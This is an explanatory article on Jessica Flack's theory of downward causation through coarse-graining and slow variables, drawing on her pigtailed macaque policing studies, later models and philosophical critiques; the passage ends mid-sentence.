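# Jessica Flack's theory of coarse-graining, slow variables and downward causation

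## What the theory says

Jessica Flack is an evolutionary biologist who directs the Collective Computation Group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. She studies how bird flocks, networks of neurons, slime moulds and other living collectives process information together. *How Nature Solves Problems Through Computation* (2017), an interview in Quanta Magazine, covers this work.

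Flack's theory is about how a group and its members affect each other. The members, which she calls components, can be cells, monkeys, people or anything else that makes its own decisions. Their interactions together produce some property of the whole. The components then estimate that property and adjust their behaviour to the estimate. Flack calls this last step downward causation, an old and disputed term.

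Downward causation is the idea that a higher level of organization can influence its parts. Everyday life seems to offer many examples, such as drivers stopping at stop signs because a government passed a law. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, summarizes the standard objection that a higher level is only a pattern in space and time produced by the activity of the parts. On this view, the higher level cannot cause what the parts do because it has no material existence of its own and no capacity to act. Flack remarks that the objection has a "turtles all the way down" problem, because the parts are themselves patterns in still smaller parts and the argument has no obvious place to stop.

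Flack's own answer does not rest on that rejoinder. She accepts that patterns do nothing by themselves and argues that components produce the effects by perceiving a pattern and responding to it. On this account, cars stop at stop signs because drivers have learned what generally happens there, not because the law itself stops them. The institute's summary of the paper, *New paper answers causation conundrum* (2017), is blunter than the paper. It says that the higher level only seems to be the cause, while the components are using summary variables to guide their decisions. Flack sets aside whether such a process meets a strict definition of causation and concentrates on where the patterns come from and when a component benefits from responding to them.

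### Coarse-graining, by scientists and by components

Coarse-graining a system means replacing detailed data about it with a simpler summary computed from those data. Temperature is the standard example. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules moving at different speeds, and its temperature is a single number that reflects the average energy of their motion. Flack usually says "average speed", which is close enough for her purpose. Physicists can use temperature to predict how heat will flow from a hot body to a cold one without describing individual molecules. The theory of heat flow is what physicists call an effective theory, one that predicts a system's behaviour without specifying all the underlying causes.

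In *Coarse-Graining*, a short essay for general readers, Flack (2017) calls a coarse-grained description "lossy but true" because it leaves out detail but adds nothing that was not in the detail. Unlike compression that only removes repetition, it also integrates over the behaviour of many parts, as an average does.

In endogenous coarse-graining, a system's own components compute the summary, whereas ordinarily a scientist chooses it. An ant following a pheromone trail uses a summary of where many earlier ants walked, and it can ignore what any one of them is doing now. This difference matters because an observer can calculate any number of averages over a colony or a market, most of them useless to the ants or the traders. Flack, Erwin and colleagues write in *Timescales, Symmetry, and Uncertainty Reduction in the Origins of Hierarchy* that the variables of interest are those against which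 components can tune their strategies. Components tune their strategies by adjusting their behaviour to their own estimates of an aggregate variable, which is a property of the whole collective.

The useful aggregate variables are mostly slow variables. A slow variable changes more slowly than the behaviour that produces it, so it predicts the future better than single events do. It must also change slowly compared with the time a component takes to estimate it, or the estimate would be out of date by the time it was made. But a variable can change too slowly to be useful. Glacial cycles, for example, unfold over more than 10,000 years, too long for even the longest-lived organism to adapt to their variation. In *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, Flack (2012) stresses that a slow variable reduces uncertainty only if the components can detect it with the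 memory and computing power they have.

Flack claims that components gain in two ways from coarse-graining. First, they have less to remember. Once a monkey has summed up a run of lost fights in a signal of submission, it can in principle forget the fights and keep the signal, though Flack admits that nobody yet knows exactly how this works. Second, components face less uncertainty. Single events fluctuate for passing reasons such as fatigue or the presence of an ally, and a summary smooths out these fluctuations. This raises the ratio of signal to noise, so the component is better informed about what to do even though the summary discards information. Flack notes that this is odd and thinks there is not yet a good language for it.

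Flack argues that lower uncertainty also lets components refine their behaviour to fit a predictable environment and try out alternatives with little loss. She compares this to RNA, where many different sequences fold into the same shape. Sequences can therefore vary widely without changing the shape, which evolves more slowly than they do.

### The loop from environment to behaviour and back

In the 2017 paper, Flack arranges these pieces in a loop. She mentions stock prices as one example of an aggregate variable, so we can use a stock market to illustrate the steps.

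The loop begins with E, the state of the environment. For a share, E is the underlying worth of the firm, which no trader can observe directly. Each trader sees some of the evidence and acts on it. M is the resulting behaviour, strategies and opinions of all the components, here the bids and offers, and P is the rule that maps E onto M. C, the collective computation, combines everything in M into a single aggregate variable, S. In the market, C is the matching of orders and S is the price. D covers both how each component estimates S and how it uses the estimate to tune its behaviour. Traders read the price and buy, sell or wait, which changes M and starts the loop again.

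Flack divides the collective computation into two phases. Components first accumulate information more or less separately, and then the group aggregates it. They compute collectively because each component has a small sample and limited computing power, a point that *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) records from her workshop talk. Flack calls it "somewhat trivial" that averaging many independent estimates helps. She is more interested in how the aggregation works: whether the contributions simply add up, how far they duplicate each other, and how easily bias or deliberate gaming can distort the result. A collective computation can also go wrong, and when asked at the workshop how it relates to collective intelligence, Flack answered that the same framework applies to collective stupidity.

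The rule D need not involve anything like thought. Flack and colleagues discuss coral reefs, whose mass is a slow variable that calms the surrounding currents. Reef animals probably don't estimate the reef's mass when they look for food or shelter, but natural selection has fitted them to life on large reefs, so their genes carry information about reef mass. Flack and colleagues leave open whether this is formally the same process as learning.

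How much of S comes from E, and how much from the components themselves? Flack proposes to measure this with mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The quantity she uses is

I(S; M | E) = H(S | E) − H(S | M, E),

where H is uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about S that remains when one knows the environment, and the second is what remains when one also knows what the components are doing. If the environment fixes S completely, nothing is left for M to explain and the quantity is zero. If the environment contributes little, the components are, in Flack's phrase, "constructing their macroscopic worlds". A share price lies between these extremes, since it is loosely tied to the firm's worth and partly a product of trading. So does power in the monkey society on which Flack built the theory,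 where power means the degree of consensus in the group that an individual can win fights.

Flack also predicts how aggregate variables change with the size of a system. Those that depend mainly on information processing should grow more than proportionally with size, while those constrained by energy should grow less than proportionally, as metabolic rate does with body mass. She cites metabolic rate as evidence for the prediction about energy and leaves the one about information processing as a conjecture.

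### Apparent and effective downward causation

Flack distinguishes a weak form of downward causation from a strong one because components rarely all perceive the same thing or respond in the same way. The weak form, apparent downward causation, requires only that some components tune to estimates of an aggregate variable. In the monkey example, one individual is enough. The estimates may be wrong, may predict nothing, and may disagree with each other. Flack deliberately keeps the requirement minimal so that researchers can follow how downward causation strengthens or weakens in a system over time.

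The strong form, effective downward causation, has five conditions. At the end of the paper, Flack also lists five conditions for a new level of organization to appear. The table shows both lists side by side.

| | Apparent downward causation | Effective downward causation | New level of organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | At least some components tune to estimates of S | Nearly all components do | Components rely on the summary more than on the behaviour beneath it |
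| Prediction | No condition | S predicts the system's future state | S is sufficient to predict the dynamics of the whole |
| Robustness | No condition | Small perturbations leave S intact | Not listed separately |
| Agreement | No condition | Components' estimates of S largely agree | Components' estimates largely agree |
| Mutual information | No condition | It rises, between components' behaviour and S, as estimates converge | It exists between the new level and behaviour one level down |
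| Accuracy | No condition | Not listed separately | Estimates come close enough to the ideal value of S to be useful |

The important addition, in the last row, is that for a new level the components' estimates must approximate, singly or together, the ideal value of S, which is the one an observer with perfect information would compute. The list for effective downward causation doesn't explicitly include this requirement. There, S only has to predict the system, and a shared mistake can do that for a while if everyone acts on it. A predictive variable can also leave a good deal for other variables to explain, so Flack requires S to be sufficient for a new level, meaning that it makes those other variables unnecessary for the prediction. Finally, components must rely on the summary more than they would if they used it now and then but still took most of their cues from single events.

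The two lists are not fully consistent. Early in the paper, Flack says that it makes sense to speak of a new level once the conditions for effective downward causation hold, but at the end she requires good approximation "in addition". She also uses mutual information inconsistently. In the general list it links S to the components' behaviour, but when she applies the list to the monkeys it links their power structure to their underlying fighting abilities. This difference matters because mutual information is symmetric, so a high value between S and M can mean either that S summarises behaviour well or that behaviour has come to conform to S. Only a comparison with something outside the loop, like fighting ability, tests whether the summary is accurate. Flack says that how accurate it must be is an open question whose answer depends on the system, so the accuracy condition is hard to apply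 until somebody sets a threshold for the case at hand.

She is more definite that estimates converge when components have similar amounts of data and similar computing power, when they learn from one another, and when the differences they are trying to learn are large and mistakes about them have serious consequences. Downward causation then reinforces itself, because components that tune to the same variable make the world they are estimating more regular.

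### Predictability against adaptability

A small calculation shows why a slow variable is both useful and risky. It is an illustration, not Flack's. Suppose a component keeps a running average of outcomes and updates it after each one:

new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × new outcome.

The weight w sets how much the latest outcome counts. If outcomes are independent and the process behind them is steady, the standard deviation of the average settles at √(w / (2 − w)) times that of a single outcome. This is about 16% for a slow average with a weight of 0.05, and about 58% for a fast average with a weight of 0.5. If the true mean jumps to a new value, the slow average needs 14 updates to cover half of the change, while the fast average needs only one.

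Suppose a contestant has an 80% chance of winning each contest, and an opponent judges it a likely winner whenever the running average of its wins is above one half. An opponent using the slow average almost never misjudges the contestant, but one using the fast average is wrong one time in five, because a single loss always pulls that average below one half. If an injury then cuts the contestant's chance of winning to 20%, the opponent using the slow average will typically keep yielding to it for more than a dozen contests.

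Which average is better depends on how often the odds flip. If they flip once in a thousand contests, the slow average is wrong for roughly 14 of them and the fast one for roughly 200. If they flip every ten contests, the slow average stays near one half and is right hardly more often than a coin toss, while the fast one is still right four times in five.

This trade-off between predictability and adaptability runs through Flack's work. She asks how large the gap should be between the speed of behaviour and the speed of its summary, which she calls time-scale separation. If the gap is too small, the summary is as erratic as the events, and if it is too large, the summary stops reflecting them. Flack and colleagues suggest that living systems avoid having to settle on one speed by keeping several, using slow variables as a reference for decisions and fast ones to register change and pass it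 upward. On their account, this is why it is useful that monkeys go on fighting a little after they have settled who is dominant. Flack has asked more than once what the best coupling between the speeds would be, but has not answered the question.

### Lock-in and uniformity

When a summary changes very slowly, components can go on using it after it has stopped tracking anything real. Flack and colleagues call this lock-in. In the 2017 paper, Flack explains why the components may not detect the mismatch. A variable that hardly changes becomes, in effect, part of their surroundings, and they can tune to it whether or not it still summarises the world well. Her example is social institutions that are highly constraining and very hard to change. She expects such a system to fail eventually, but thinks failure may take longer when the time-scale separation is very large, so a summary can last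 a long time without being accurate.

The other danger Flack sees is that components' strategies will be too similar. Effective downward causation requires components to agree in their estimates of S, but not about what to do. Near-uniform strategies would probably make a collective sensitive to small shocks and push it towards what physicists call a critical point, where a slight change in the parts can alter the whole. Suppose a hundred traders all read the same price correctly. If each plans to sell at a different price, a small dip sets off one or two sales, but if they all plan to sell at the same price, the same dip can set off a hundred.

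"Life's Information Hierarchy", a 2014 essay by Flack that Krakauer reprinted in *Worlds Hidden in Plain Sight*, treats it as an advantage that shared estimates make everyone more likely to tune the same way. By 2017 her emphasis had shifted to how differences between components, for instance in the resources they hold, keep their strategies different even when their estimates agree. The 2014 essay also describes a benefit and a drawback of being near a critical point: important changes among the parts show up quickly in the whole, but small changes can also cause large institutional shifts, and then the slow variable is no longer much use for prediction.

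### From slow variables to the Hourglass Theory

The theory began as an attempt to explain why life is organized in levels, from genomes and cells up to societies. Flack wrote the chapter on time-scales with Doug Erwin, Tanya Elliot and David Krakauer, and cites it as a work of 2011 in one place and of 2013 in another. In it, they hypothesize that groups form because they build slow variables and so make the world more predictable for their members. This reverses the usual approach in evolutionary theory, which treats the origin of groups as a puzzle because joining a group tends to reduce how much its members reproduce. The chapter already contains the main ingredients of the later theory, including endogenous coarse-graining and lock-in, alongside case studies of monkeys and reefs.

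"Life's Information Hierarchy" extended the claim to biological systems in general. Flack set only two conditions for a new level there: greater reliance on the summary and broad agreement about it. She was also warier of the term "downward causation", which she later adopted. She wrote that consolidating levels give "the appearance of downward causation", and that increased predictability can look like a product of downward causation until someone analyses the bottom-up mechanisms. Her 2017 version of the essay, for a Cambridge University Press book, keeps the same core. Her paper on downward causation, published later that year, includes the weak and strong forms, the longer lists of conditions and a comparison with deep neural networks.

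Since then Flack has been recasting the idea as a theory of emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack. She calls it the Hourglass Theory. It opposes a familiar maxim of complexity science, that complex wholes arise from simple parts. A lecture summary in Complexity Explorer's *Collective Computation* rejects the maxim because cells, neurons, bees and humans are often complex themselves, and prone to error. In *Complexity begets complexity*, the abstract of a keynote talk, Flack says simplicity results when components coarse-grain the complexity around them and tune to the regularities they think they see. The hourglass's narrow waist presumably represents the simple summary they form.

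The Hourglass Theory is still a sketch and appears to exist in public only as talks and abstracts, without a full paper that others could test. Flack gave a workshop talk called "Hourglass Emergence" in 2022 and another under the same title later that year, in which she presented it as one of three principles of collective computation, along with downward causation through coarse-graining and channel switching. Channel switching is meant to formalize the passage from "micro-macro causality to macro-macro causality", which seems to be the point at which one aggregate variable begins to drive another. Flack described this principle as preliminary.

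## The monkey society on which the theory was built

Most of the evidence for Flack's theory comes from one captive group of pigtailed macaques, monkeys native to south-east Asia, at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center near Lawrenceville, Georgia. The group had 84 members, of whom 48 were socially mature: four adult males, 25 adult females and 19 subadults. Females stayed for life, while staff regularly removed young males to imitate how they leave their birth group in the wild.

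Between June and October 1998, Flack watched the monkeys from a tower above their outdoor compound. She scanned the compound for the start of any fight or signal of submission, then followed each fight to its end and noted who attacked, who gave way and who stepped in. The core data cover 156 hours with the whole group present. Later papers, some published almost twenty years afterwards, use the same data.

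### Fights and the signal that settles them

Whether a macaque wins a fight depends partly on lasting advantages, such as size, experience and allies, and partly on passing circumstances. Flack saw 761 pairs of mature animals fight. The outcome changed from one fight to the next 292 times in all, and up to 11 times in a single pair.

After losing often enough to the same opponent, a macaque begins to signal that it expects to lose again. It silently draws back its lips and the corners of its mouth to show some of its teeth. Flack and de Waal argued in *Context modulates signal meaning in primate communication* (2007) that the meaning of this bared-teeth display depends on when it is given. During a fight, it means the animal is about to withdraw. In a calm moment, such as when another monkey walks past, it means the sender accepts the subordinate role and will yield in future conflicts too.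 Flack calls this a primitive social contract. Pairs that exchange the signal in calm moments groom each other and reconcile more, and fight less, than pairs that signal only during fights. Flack and de Waal conclude that the signal itself improves the relationship.

The calm signal hardly ever changes direction. Of the 704 pairs that exchanged it, only two reversed, once each. Flack concludes that signals change about 165 times more slowly than fight outcomes, but the raw counts give a ratio of about 135. Fight outcomes changed 292 times in 761 pairs, or 0.384 times per pair, and signals changed twice in 704 pairs, or 0.0028 times per pair. The difference seems to come from rounding, since dividing Flack's rounded hourly rate for fights, 0.003, by the unrounded rate for signals gives 165. Neither ratio is precise, because two more reversals would have halved it.

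Comparing pairs in this way also makes the signal look steadier, because a pair that signals only once cannot show a reversal. *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species* (Flack, de Waal and Krakauer, 2005) reports 1,218 calm signals over the 156 hours, fewer than two per signalling pair, and 2,409 aggressive encounters. If we count only repeat encounters, fight outcomes changed roughly 18% of the time and signals about 0.4% of the time, a ratio of around 45. This estimate is rough because the totals probably include some encounters with juveniles, but the signal is still far steadier than the outcomes of the fights behind it.

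### Power as a consensus

Flack works out an animal's power from the calm signals it receives. Her simple formula is

power = number of signals received × number of different signallers.

The 2005 paper on policing cost uses an older version of the score, in which the second factor is the Shannon entropy of the signals, a measure of how evenly they come from different senders. Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2013), in *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, treat the number of signallers as a rough substitute for entropy that is less cognitively demanding for an animal. The table compares the two scores for four invented monkeys, with entropy in bits.

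| Signals received | Simple score | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from each of 10 animals | 1,000 | 332 |
| 1 from each of 10 animals | 100 | 33 |
| 100 from one animal | 100 | 0 |
| 91 from one animal, 1 from each of 9 others | 1,000 | 72 |

The simple score gives the first and last monkeys equal power, although nearly all of the last one's signals come from a single animal. Flack uses the simple score because it approximates the entropy scores well in the real group. Entropy scores in that group ranged from 0 to about 1,100, with a mean of 81. The distribution was long-tailed, with low scores for most animals and very high scores for a few.

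### Why policing is cheap for a few animals

Macaques often join other monkeys' fights, usually to take a side. In policing, a third party tries to stop a fight without favouring anyone, by approaching, standing between the opponents or threatening both. The whole group benefits from the peace, but only the intervener risks attack, so it is puzzling that any animal polices.

Flack and colleagues argue that intervening carries little risk for an animal that everyone in the fight regards as much stronger. If all the monkeys had similar power, an intervener would often face an opponent about as strong as itself. When the distribution of power has a long tail, a few animals are so much more powerful than the rest that hardly any others challenge them. Mature animals met an aggressive response 37 of the 447 times they policed (8%) and 164 of the 1,135 times they took sides (14%).

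Policing calmed or ended the fight in 189 cases. The alpha, beta and delta males and the alpha female, who had the four highest power scores, accounted for about 138 of these successes. The other 44 animals averaged little more than one each. (The paper gives their average as 5.8, which is inconsistent with its own total.) The four animals nearly always policed fights involving monkeys unrelated to them, so protecting relatives does not explain their policing. These are correlations, however, and don't show whether power makes policing easier or whether breaking up fights also earns a monkey more signals.

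### The knockout experiment

To find out what policing does for the group, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) temporarily removed most of the police. *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* calls this a knockout, after the genetic technique of disabling a gene to learn its function. Once every two weeks, on a randomly chosen day, the researchers confined the alpha, beta and delta males indoors for ten hours. The males could still hear the others and had limited sight of them, but little physical contact. The researchers waited two hours for the disturbance to die down, then observed the group for eight hours. They left the alpha female in the group because removing her might have upset the female hierarchy.

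The researchers compared 78 hours of knockout data with the 156 normal hours on 32 measures for the 45 remaining mature animals. Without the three males, aggression became more intense, monkeys bit more often, and more of them joined attacks that others had begun. The average share of an animal's conflicts that ended in friendly contact fell from 25% to 17%. Grooming and play declined, and no other monkey took over the policing.

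The main change seems to have been in how fights developed, because conflicts per hour rose only from 7.1 to 7.3. However, the first figure includes the three males' own fights.

Flack and colleagues also checked two rival explanations. If the males' absence had set off a contest for the top ranks, subordinates should have attacked their superiors more, but they attacked them less. If losing any member disturbed the group, the permanent removal of a sick, low-ranking female late in the study should have had similar effects, but it did not.

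*Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) used the same experiment to study which monkeys groomed, played, sat touching and sat close together. Taking three animals out of a network automatically shrinks it, so the researchers deleted the males from the normal data before comparing it with data from the knockout days. The remaining monkeys still had fewer grooming and play partners on the knockout days. The number of partners they sat touching did not change significantly, and the number they sat close to rose slightly, if anything. The effect was therefore narrower than the paper's abstract suggests, which describes all four networks as smaller.

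These results come from about ten removal days in a single group whose members react to one another, so the 45 animals are not 45 independent tests. More importantly for Flack's theory, the knockout removed policing but not the monkeys' perception of power. The remaining monkeys had no reason to forget within ten hours who was powerful, and they could still hear the removed males. According to the 2005 knockout paper, power makes policing possible and policing shapes social networks, so power structure "feeds back down to the individual level". The experiment supports the claim that policing shapes networks, but it does not show that any monkey was responding to an estimate of power.

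### How easily fights could spread

In *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system*, Daniels, Krakauer and Flack (2017) asked how close the group was to a critical point, which they defined as the state in which average fight size responds most strongly to a small increase in the animals' readiness to fight. Their data were 994 fights, each involving 2 to 31 mature animals.

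They first tried three models of how monkeys join fights. A model in which each animal joins independently, at its own observed rate, failed to reproduce the distribution of fight sizes. The distribution was reproduced both by a model that matches how often each pair of monkeys appears in the same fight and by a contagion model, in which one animal joining a fight triggers another to join.

The researchers then used the two successful models to simulate groups in which some animals fought continuously. Sensitivity peaked when three to five animals did so, or two to three if the researchers picked the most influential ones. In the contagion model, the group becomes unstable once each animal that joins a fight draws in more than one other on average.

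The most influential monkeys tended to be in the bottom tenth of the power distribution. Daniels and colleagues suggest that other monkeys could move the group towards or away from the critical point by attacking these animals or protecting them, for example by policing. The forcing was all simulated, so nobody has shown that real monkeys control their group's distance from the critical point in this way. If the models are right, a few persistent fighters could bring on much larger fights. Large fights can change alliances and the power structure, so a structure that stayed steady for one summer was not necessarily hard to upset.

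### How accurately a group could compute power

In *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures*, Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2018) used another model to study whether the monkeys' separate decisions could add up to an accurate picture of who is strong. They simulated animals deciding who was dominant, combined these decisions into a power structure by several alternative rules, and measured the mutual information between each result and the animals' true fighting abilities. Conflicts of interest could make the power structure more accurate, to the benefit of all. This is plausibly because an animal that would rather dominate needs more evidence before it concedes, so fewer hasty mistakes enter the collective result. Changing the penalty for waiting to decide also changed the shape of the power structure.

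The model shows that such a process can infer fighting ability, but not how well the Yerkes monkeys inferred it, because nobody measured their fighting ability separately from their fights.

### The macaques and the conditions for effective downward causation

Flack writes only that the macaque system begins to show her strong form of downward causation "when/if" the conditions hold, and the evidence that they hold is uneven.

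The claim that power scores are predictive has the best support, since monkeys with high scores police more successfully and meet less retaliation. But the scores and the policing records come from the same months, so these are correlations between animals, not forecasts of later events.

The evidence for robustness depends partly on the choice of period. Flack calls the observation period stable, by which she means that no signal reversals changed an animal's power score. In any period that meets this definition, signals will almost inevitably appear to change slowly. The two reversals she did see presumably had too little effect to count, though by her formula any new signaller raises a score.

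Flack also did not measure how fast power changes. She argues that it must change more slowly than any one relationship, because many signals have to change before a power score does, but says she has too little data to estimate the rate. The knockout gives better evidence of robustness, because the hierarchy held while three of its top animals were absent.

It is harder to establish whether nearly all the monkeys use estimates of power. They do use the signals. After signalling, a subordinate spends more time near the receiver, which Flack counts as a simple case of effective downward causation within a pair. But a monkey that gives way to the alpha male may be relying only on its own history with him. To show that it uses power, researchers would have to show that it also responds to what the rest of the group thinks of him. Flack infers from behaviour that monkeys can roughly estimate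 their own power, and in 2012 she was still looking for the rules of thumb they might use. She also reports that monkeys that receive more signals interact more, but her count of interactions includes the signals received, which guarantees some correlation.

No study of this group measured agreement between individual monkeys' estimates. A power score is the researchers' summary of many animals' signals, and Brush and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting ranking might not match any single monkey's. The concentration of signals on a few animals suggests broad agreement about who is at the top, but it is weaker evidence of agreement about the rest. Of the 1,128 possible pairs among the 48 animals, 424 never exchanged a calm signal while Flack was watching.

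Only the 2018 model supports the condition about mutual information. Testing whether mutual information rises as estimates converge would require watching a power structure form, but this group had existed since 1985. The weak form of downward causation is easier to accept because it requires only one animal, and the four main police are good candidates. The macaques provide a detailed hypothesis about the strong form and a partial test of it.

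### Other groups and other species

The closest replication covers seven captive groups of rhesus macaques, a related species, at the California National Primate Research Center. Beisner, Hannibal and colleagues (2016), in *Social power, conflict policing, and the role of subordination signals*, found a long-tailed distribution of power in every group. In six of the seven, animals with more power policed impartially more often. In the seventh, dominance rank, calculated from aggression, predicted policing better than power did. Rank was also the better predictor of interventions on behalf of unrelated, weaker animals in two groups.

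The group in which power failed on both counts was unstable, and on two recent occasions one family had overthrown another. This suggests that the link between power and policing may weaken when a hierarchy is unsettled, which the Yerkes data exclude by definition.

Beisner and colleagues also found that two monkeys had a clearer dominance relationship if a chain of signals connected them through other animals, even when the two never signalled to each other. Monkeys might learn where they stand by watching others, which would help them estimate power. Beisner's team concedes that its data do not show whether the animals inferred anything. The team also did not compare how fast signals and fights change, so the Yerkes group remains the main source for that comparison.

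Policing by a few top animals occurs in chimpanzees as well as macaques. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012), by Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues, describes a captive group in which only the alpha and beta males policed.

A recent experiment on birds bears more directly on the question of time-scales. In *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, van der Marel, Francis and colleagues (2026) removed individual monk parakeets from captive groups, let the groups settle and then returned the birds. Every three days, they classified whether each group's members mostly attacked birds just below them in rank, birds far below them, or any lower-ranked bird. Groups left alone kept the same pattern throughout. In the experimental groups, the pattern shifted repeatedly, and about half of the shifts came directly after a removal or return.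 A pattern of aggression is not the same as power, and parakeets may differ from macaques, but the experiment shows that a property of a whole group can change within days. Researchers therefore need to measure how slowly macaque power changes, and can't infer that it is slow just because it summarizes many interactions.

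## How others have used and disputed the theory

The fullest application of Flack's framework is a simulation of how political opinions form. In *An Investigation into the Causal Mechanism of Political Opinion Dynamics*, Widler, Kamińska and colleagues (2025) looked for each of her five conditions for effective downward causation in an artificial society of 2,500 agents.

### A model of political opinion

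Each agent belongs to a community and keeps a tally of points for every option on an issue. Its opinion is the option with the most points. At every step, each agent meets another at random and hears that agent's opinion but not its tally. The listener then adds one point to that option if the speaker is from another community, and up to 20 if they share a community. In the strictest version, agents ignore members of other communities, so opinions spread between communities only through agents that leave one and later join another.

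The model has three layers. An agent's opinion summarizes its past encounters, a community's leading opinion summarizes its members' opinions, and the society's leading opinion summarizes the communities' leading opinions.

How these layers develop depends mainly on how often agents move. When none moved and agents ignored outsiders, each community agreed internally within about 500 steps, but the communities continued to disagree. When 1% of agents left their community at each step, the whole society usually agreed within about 2,000 steps.

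The process was slower when agents moved less often. Widler and colleagues closely examined one such run, with eight communities and five options, in which about one agent left its community every four steps. By step 200 each community had settled on an option, but not all on the same one. The option then leading in the society as a whole kept its lead, and the communities that had settled on other options began switching to it around step 22,400. Everyone agreed by step 55,000.

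Widler and colleagues interpret this as downward causation, at first from communities to their members and later from the society to its communities. The mechanism is that agents become harder to persuade as their tallies grow. In one community, the lead that contrary messages had to overcome rose from about 2 points at the start to about 10,000 at step 200. An agent therefore hears from much of its community before it changes its mind, and by then its tally reflects the majority opinion.

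The researchers calculated how mixed opinions were within each community and how similar the communities were to each other. They also say that mutual information between the levels increased, but they did not calculate it. The two indices they did calculate measure agreement, not influence. Downward causation would increase agreement, but agreement would also grow if agents simply copied whoever they met.

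Several of Flack's conditions also follow from the model's design. Agents never forget, so each new message has less influence and opinions are bound to change more slowly. All members of a community sample the same population by the same rule, which makes it likely that they will all use the summary and agree about it. Flack distinguishes agreement about a summary from uniform behaviour, but the model cannot, because an agent's estimate of the majority opinion is also its own opinion.

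The model also has no external environment, and no option is better than another, so it can't test Widler and colleagues' suggestion that the slow route leads to a better-informed consensus. They base that suggestion on other research linking a temporary diversity of views with better decisions. The simulation shows that simple rules are enough to produce consensus in stages, but not that people follow those rules. The researchers also suggest that communities stay polarized when they receive different pictures of the majority view, and they acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs testing on real societies.

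### Does tuning count as causation?

The rule agents use to update their tallies doesn't include the society's leading opinion. Anyone who knew the tallies and the encounters could work out every later opinion without it. It is therefore unclear in what sense the leading opinion causes anything, a question Flack set aside in 2017.

Hardly anyone seems to have challenged Flack's theory in print. Among works that cite Flack, *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) comes closest to a criticism. It warns that coarse-graining can fail in systems that are far from equilibrium or have feedback across several scales, and most of the collectives Flack studies are such systems. However, the warning concerns summaries that scientists choose. The paper suggests updating the summary as the system changes, which is roughly what Flack thinks components do for themselves. The other relevant arguments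 come from a wider debate about levels and causes and were not responses to Flack.

### The sceptic's case

Six years before Flack's paper, the physicist Sean Carroll called downward causation misguided in a blog post, *Downward Causation*, while admitting that the subject was outside his field. He argued mainly that a description of the world in terms of atoms and forces is closed, meaning it has as many equations as unknowns. These equations already determine what each atom will do, so any further influence from a higher level would either be redundant or contradict them.

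Carroll considers higher-level things such as temperature and baseball real because they belong to descriptions that work on their own terms. He pictures these descriptions side by side, with a map showing which states of one correspond to which states of another. He thinks confusion begins when people mix the descriptions, for instance by asking how their feelings affect their protons.

In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2012), Butterfield also holds that higher-level causation can "ride free" of reduction to a lower level. Unlike Carroll, he uses coarse-graining to describe several kinds of top-down causation within ordinary dynamics.

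Flack can accept most of Carroll's argument, since she agrees that the components do all the causing. But the argument also makes her term "downward causation" look unnecessary. If a complete description of a monkey includes its memories, it already includes the monkey's estimate of another monkey's power. That estimate guides its behaviour, so the group's actual power structure seems to have no further causal role.

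One reply is that the monkey's estimate has causes too. If a change in the power structure would change the estimate, and the new estimate would change the monkey's behaviour, then the power structure is an earlier cause in the same chain. Carroll's argument rules out an extra force, but it doesn't rule out this kind of causal chain.

### The interventionist's case

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher Jim Woodward defends downward causation using an interventionist definition of cause. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would bring about a regular change in Y. The causation is downward when X is at a higher level than Y.

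Many philosophers object that a whole cannot cause changes in its own parts because it is not distinct from them. Amin reports in *The Philosopher's Error* that enthusiasts and sceptics about levels both reject downward causation on such grounds, but he argues that wholes can constrain their parts. Craver, in *Ontological novelty and emergence*, calls talk of downward causation misleading when applied to individual mechanisms.

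Woodward agrees that wholes do not cause their parts, but says that this objection to downward causation misses what scientists mean. In his view, causes and effects are variables, such as voltage or rank, not things, such as membranes or monkeys. He considers two variables distinct enough for one to cause the other if each can be set to any of its values regardless of the other's value.

His main example is the nerve cell. The voltage across the cell's membrane affects how easily ions pass through the membrane's channels, and the flow of ions changes the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley separated the two effects with a device called a voltage clamp, which held the voltage at a level they chose, so the channels could no longer change it. Any response in the channels then had to come from the voltage, although the channels are parts of the membrane.

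This test suits Flack's theory, but her variables do not automatically pass it. A power score is calculated from signals, so nobody can change the score without changing at least one signal. The claim therefore has to include a time lag, because a score today and behaviour tomorrow are distinct enough for the test.

Woodward also requires a cause to have the same effect however that cause comes about. Under Flack's simple formula, very different patterns of signals can produce the same power score. If ten animals would give way to one monkey but only one would give way to another monkey with the same score, the score has no uniform effect. It would therefore not be a cause of giving way in Woodward's sense, though a better summary of the same signals might be.

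A footnote in Woodward's paper comes particularly close to Flack's view, although he does not cite her. In it, he credits the philosopher William Wimsatt with the point that what organisms can perceive affects what causes their behaviour. Someone who runs from a tiger responds to the fact that it is a tiger, and would still run if its molecules were arranged slightly differently. On this view, a coarse-grained variable can be the real cause because the component cannot detect anything finer.

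### The information-theoretic case

Another group, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, looks for higher-level causes in a system's statistics. In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), they accept the sceptic's premise that a summary predicts nothing more once the complete state of the parts is known, and they compare the summary with each part separately. In the simplest version of their definition, a summary exerts downward causation if it predicts something about one part's future that no single part predicts.

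Their smallest example is a row of randomly set switches. At the next step, one switch takes a value that depends on whether an odd or even number of switches were on, and the others are reset at random. Knowing the state of any single switch doesn't help predict the outcome, but the states of all the switches together determine it. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) applies a measure based on interventions to a three-switch version and finds one bit of downward causation on the switch that follows the rule and none on the other two.

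Whether the number is odd or even is nearly the opposite of a slow variable, because flipping any one switch changes it. Flack's summaries are supposed to survive small changes, and many components should hold similar information about them. This creates a difficulty for the practical test that Rosas and colleagues propose for large systems. The test takes the information that the summary gives about a part's next state and subtracts the information that each part gives about it:

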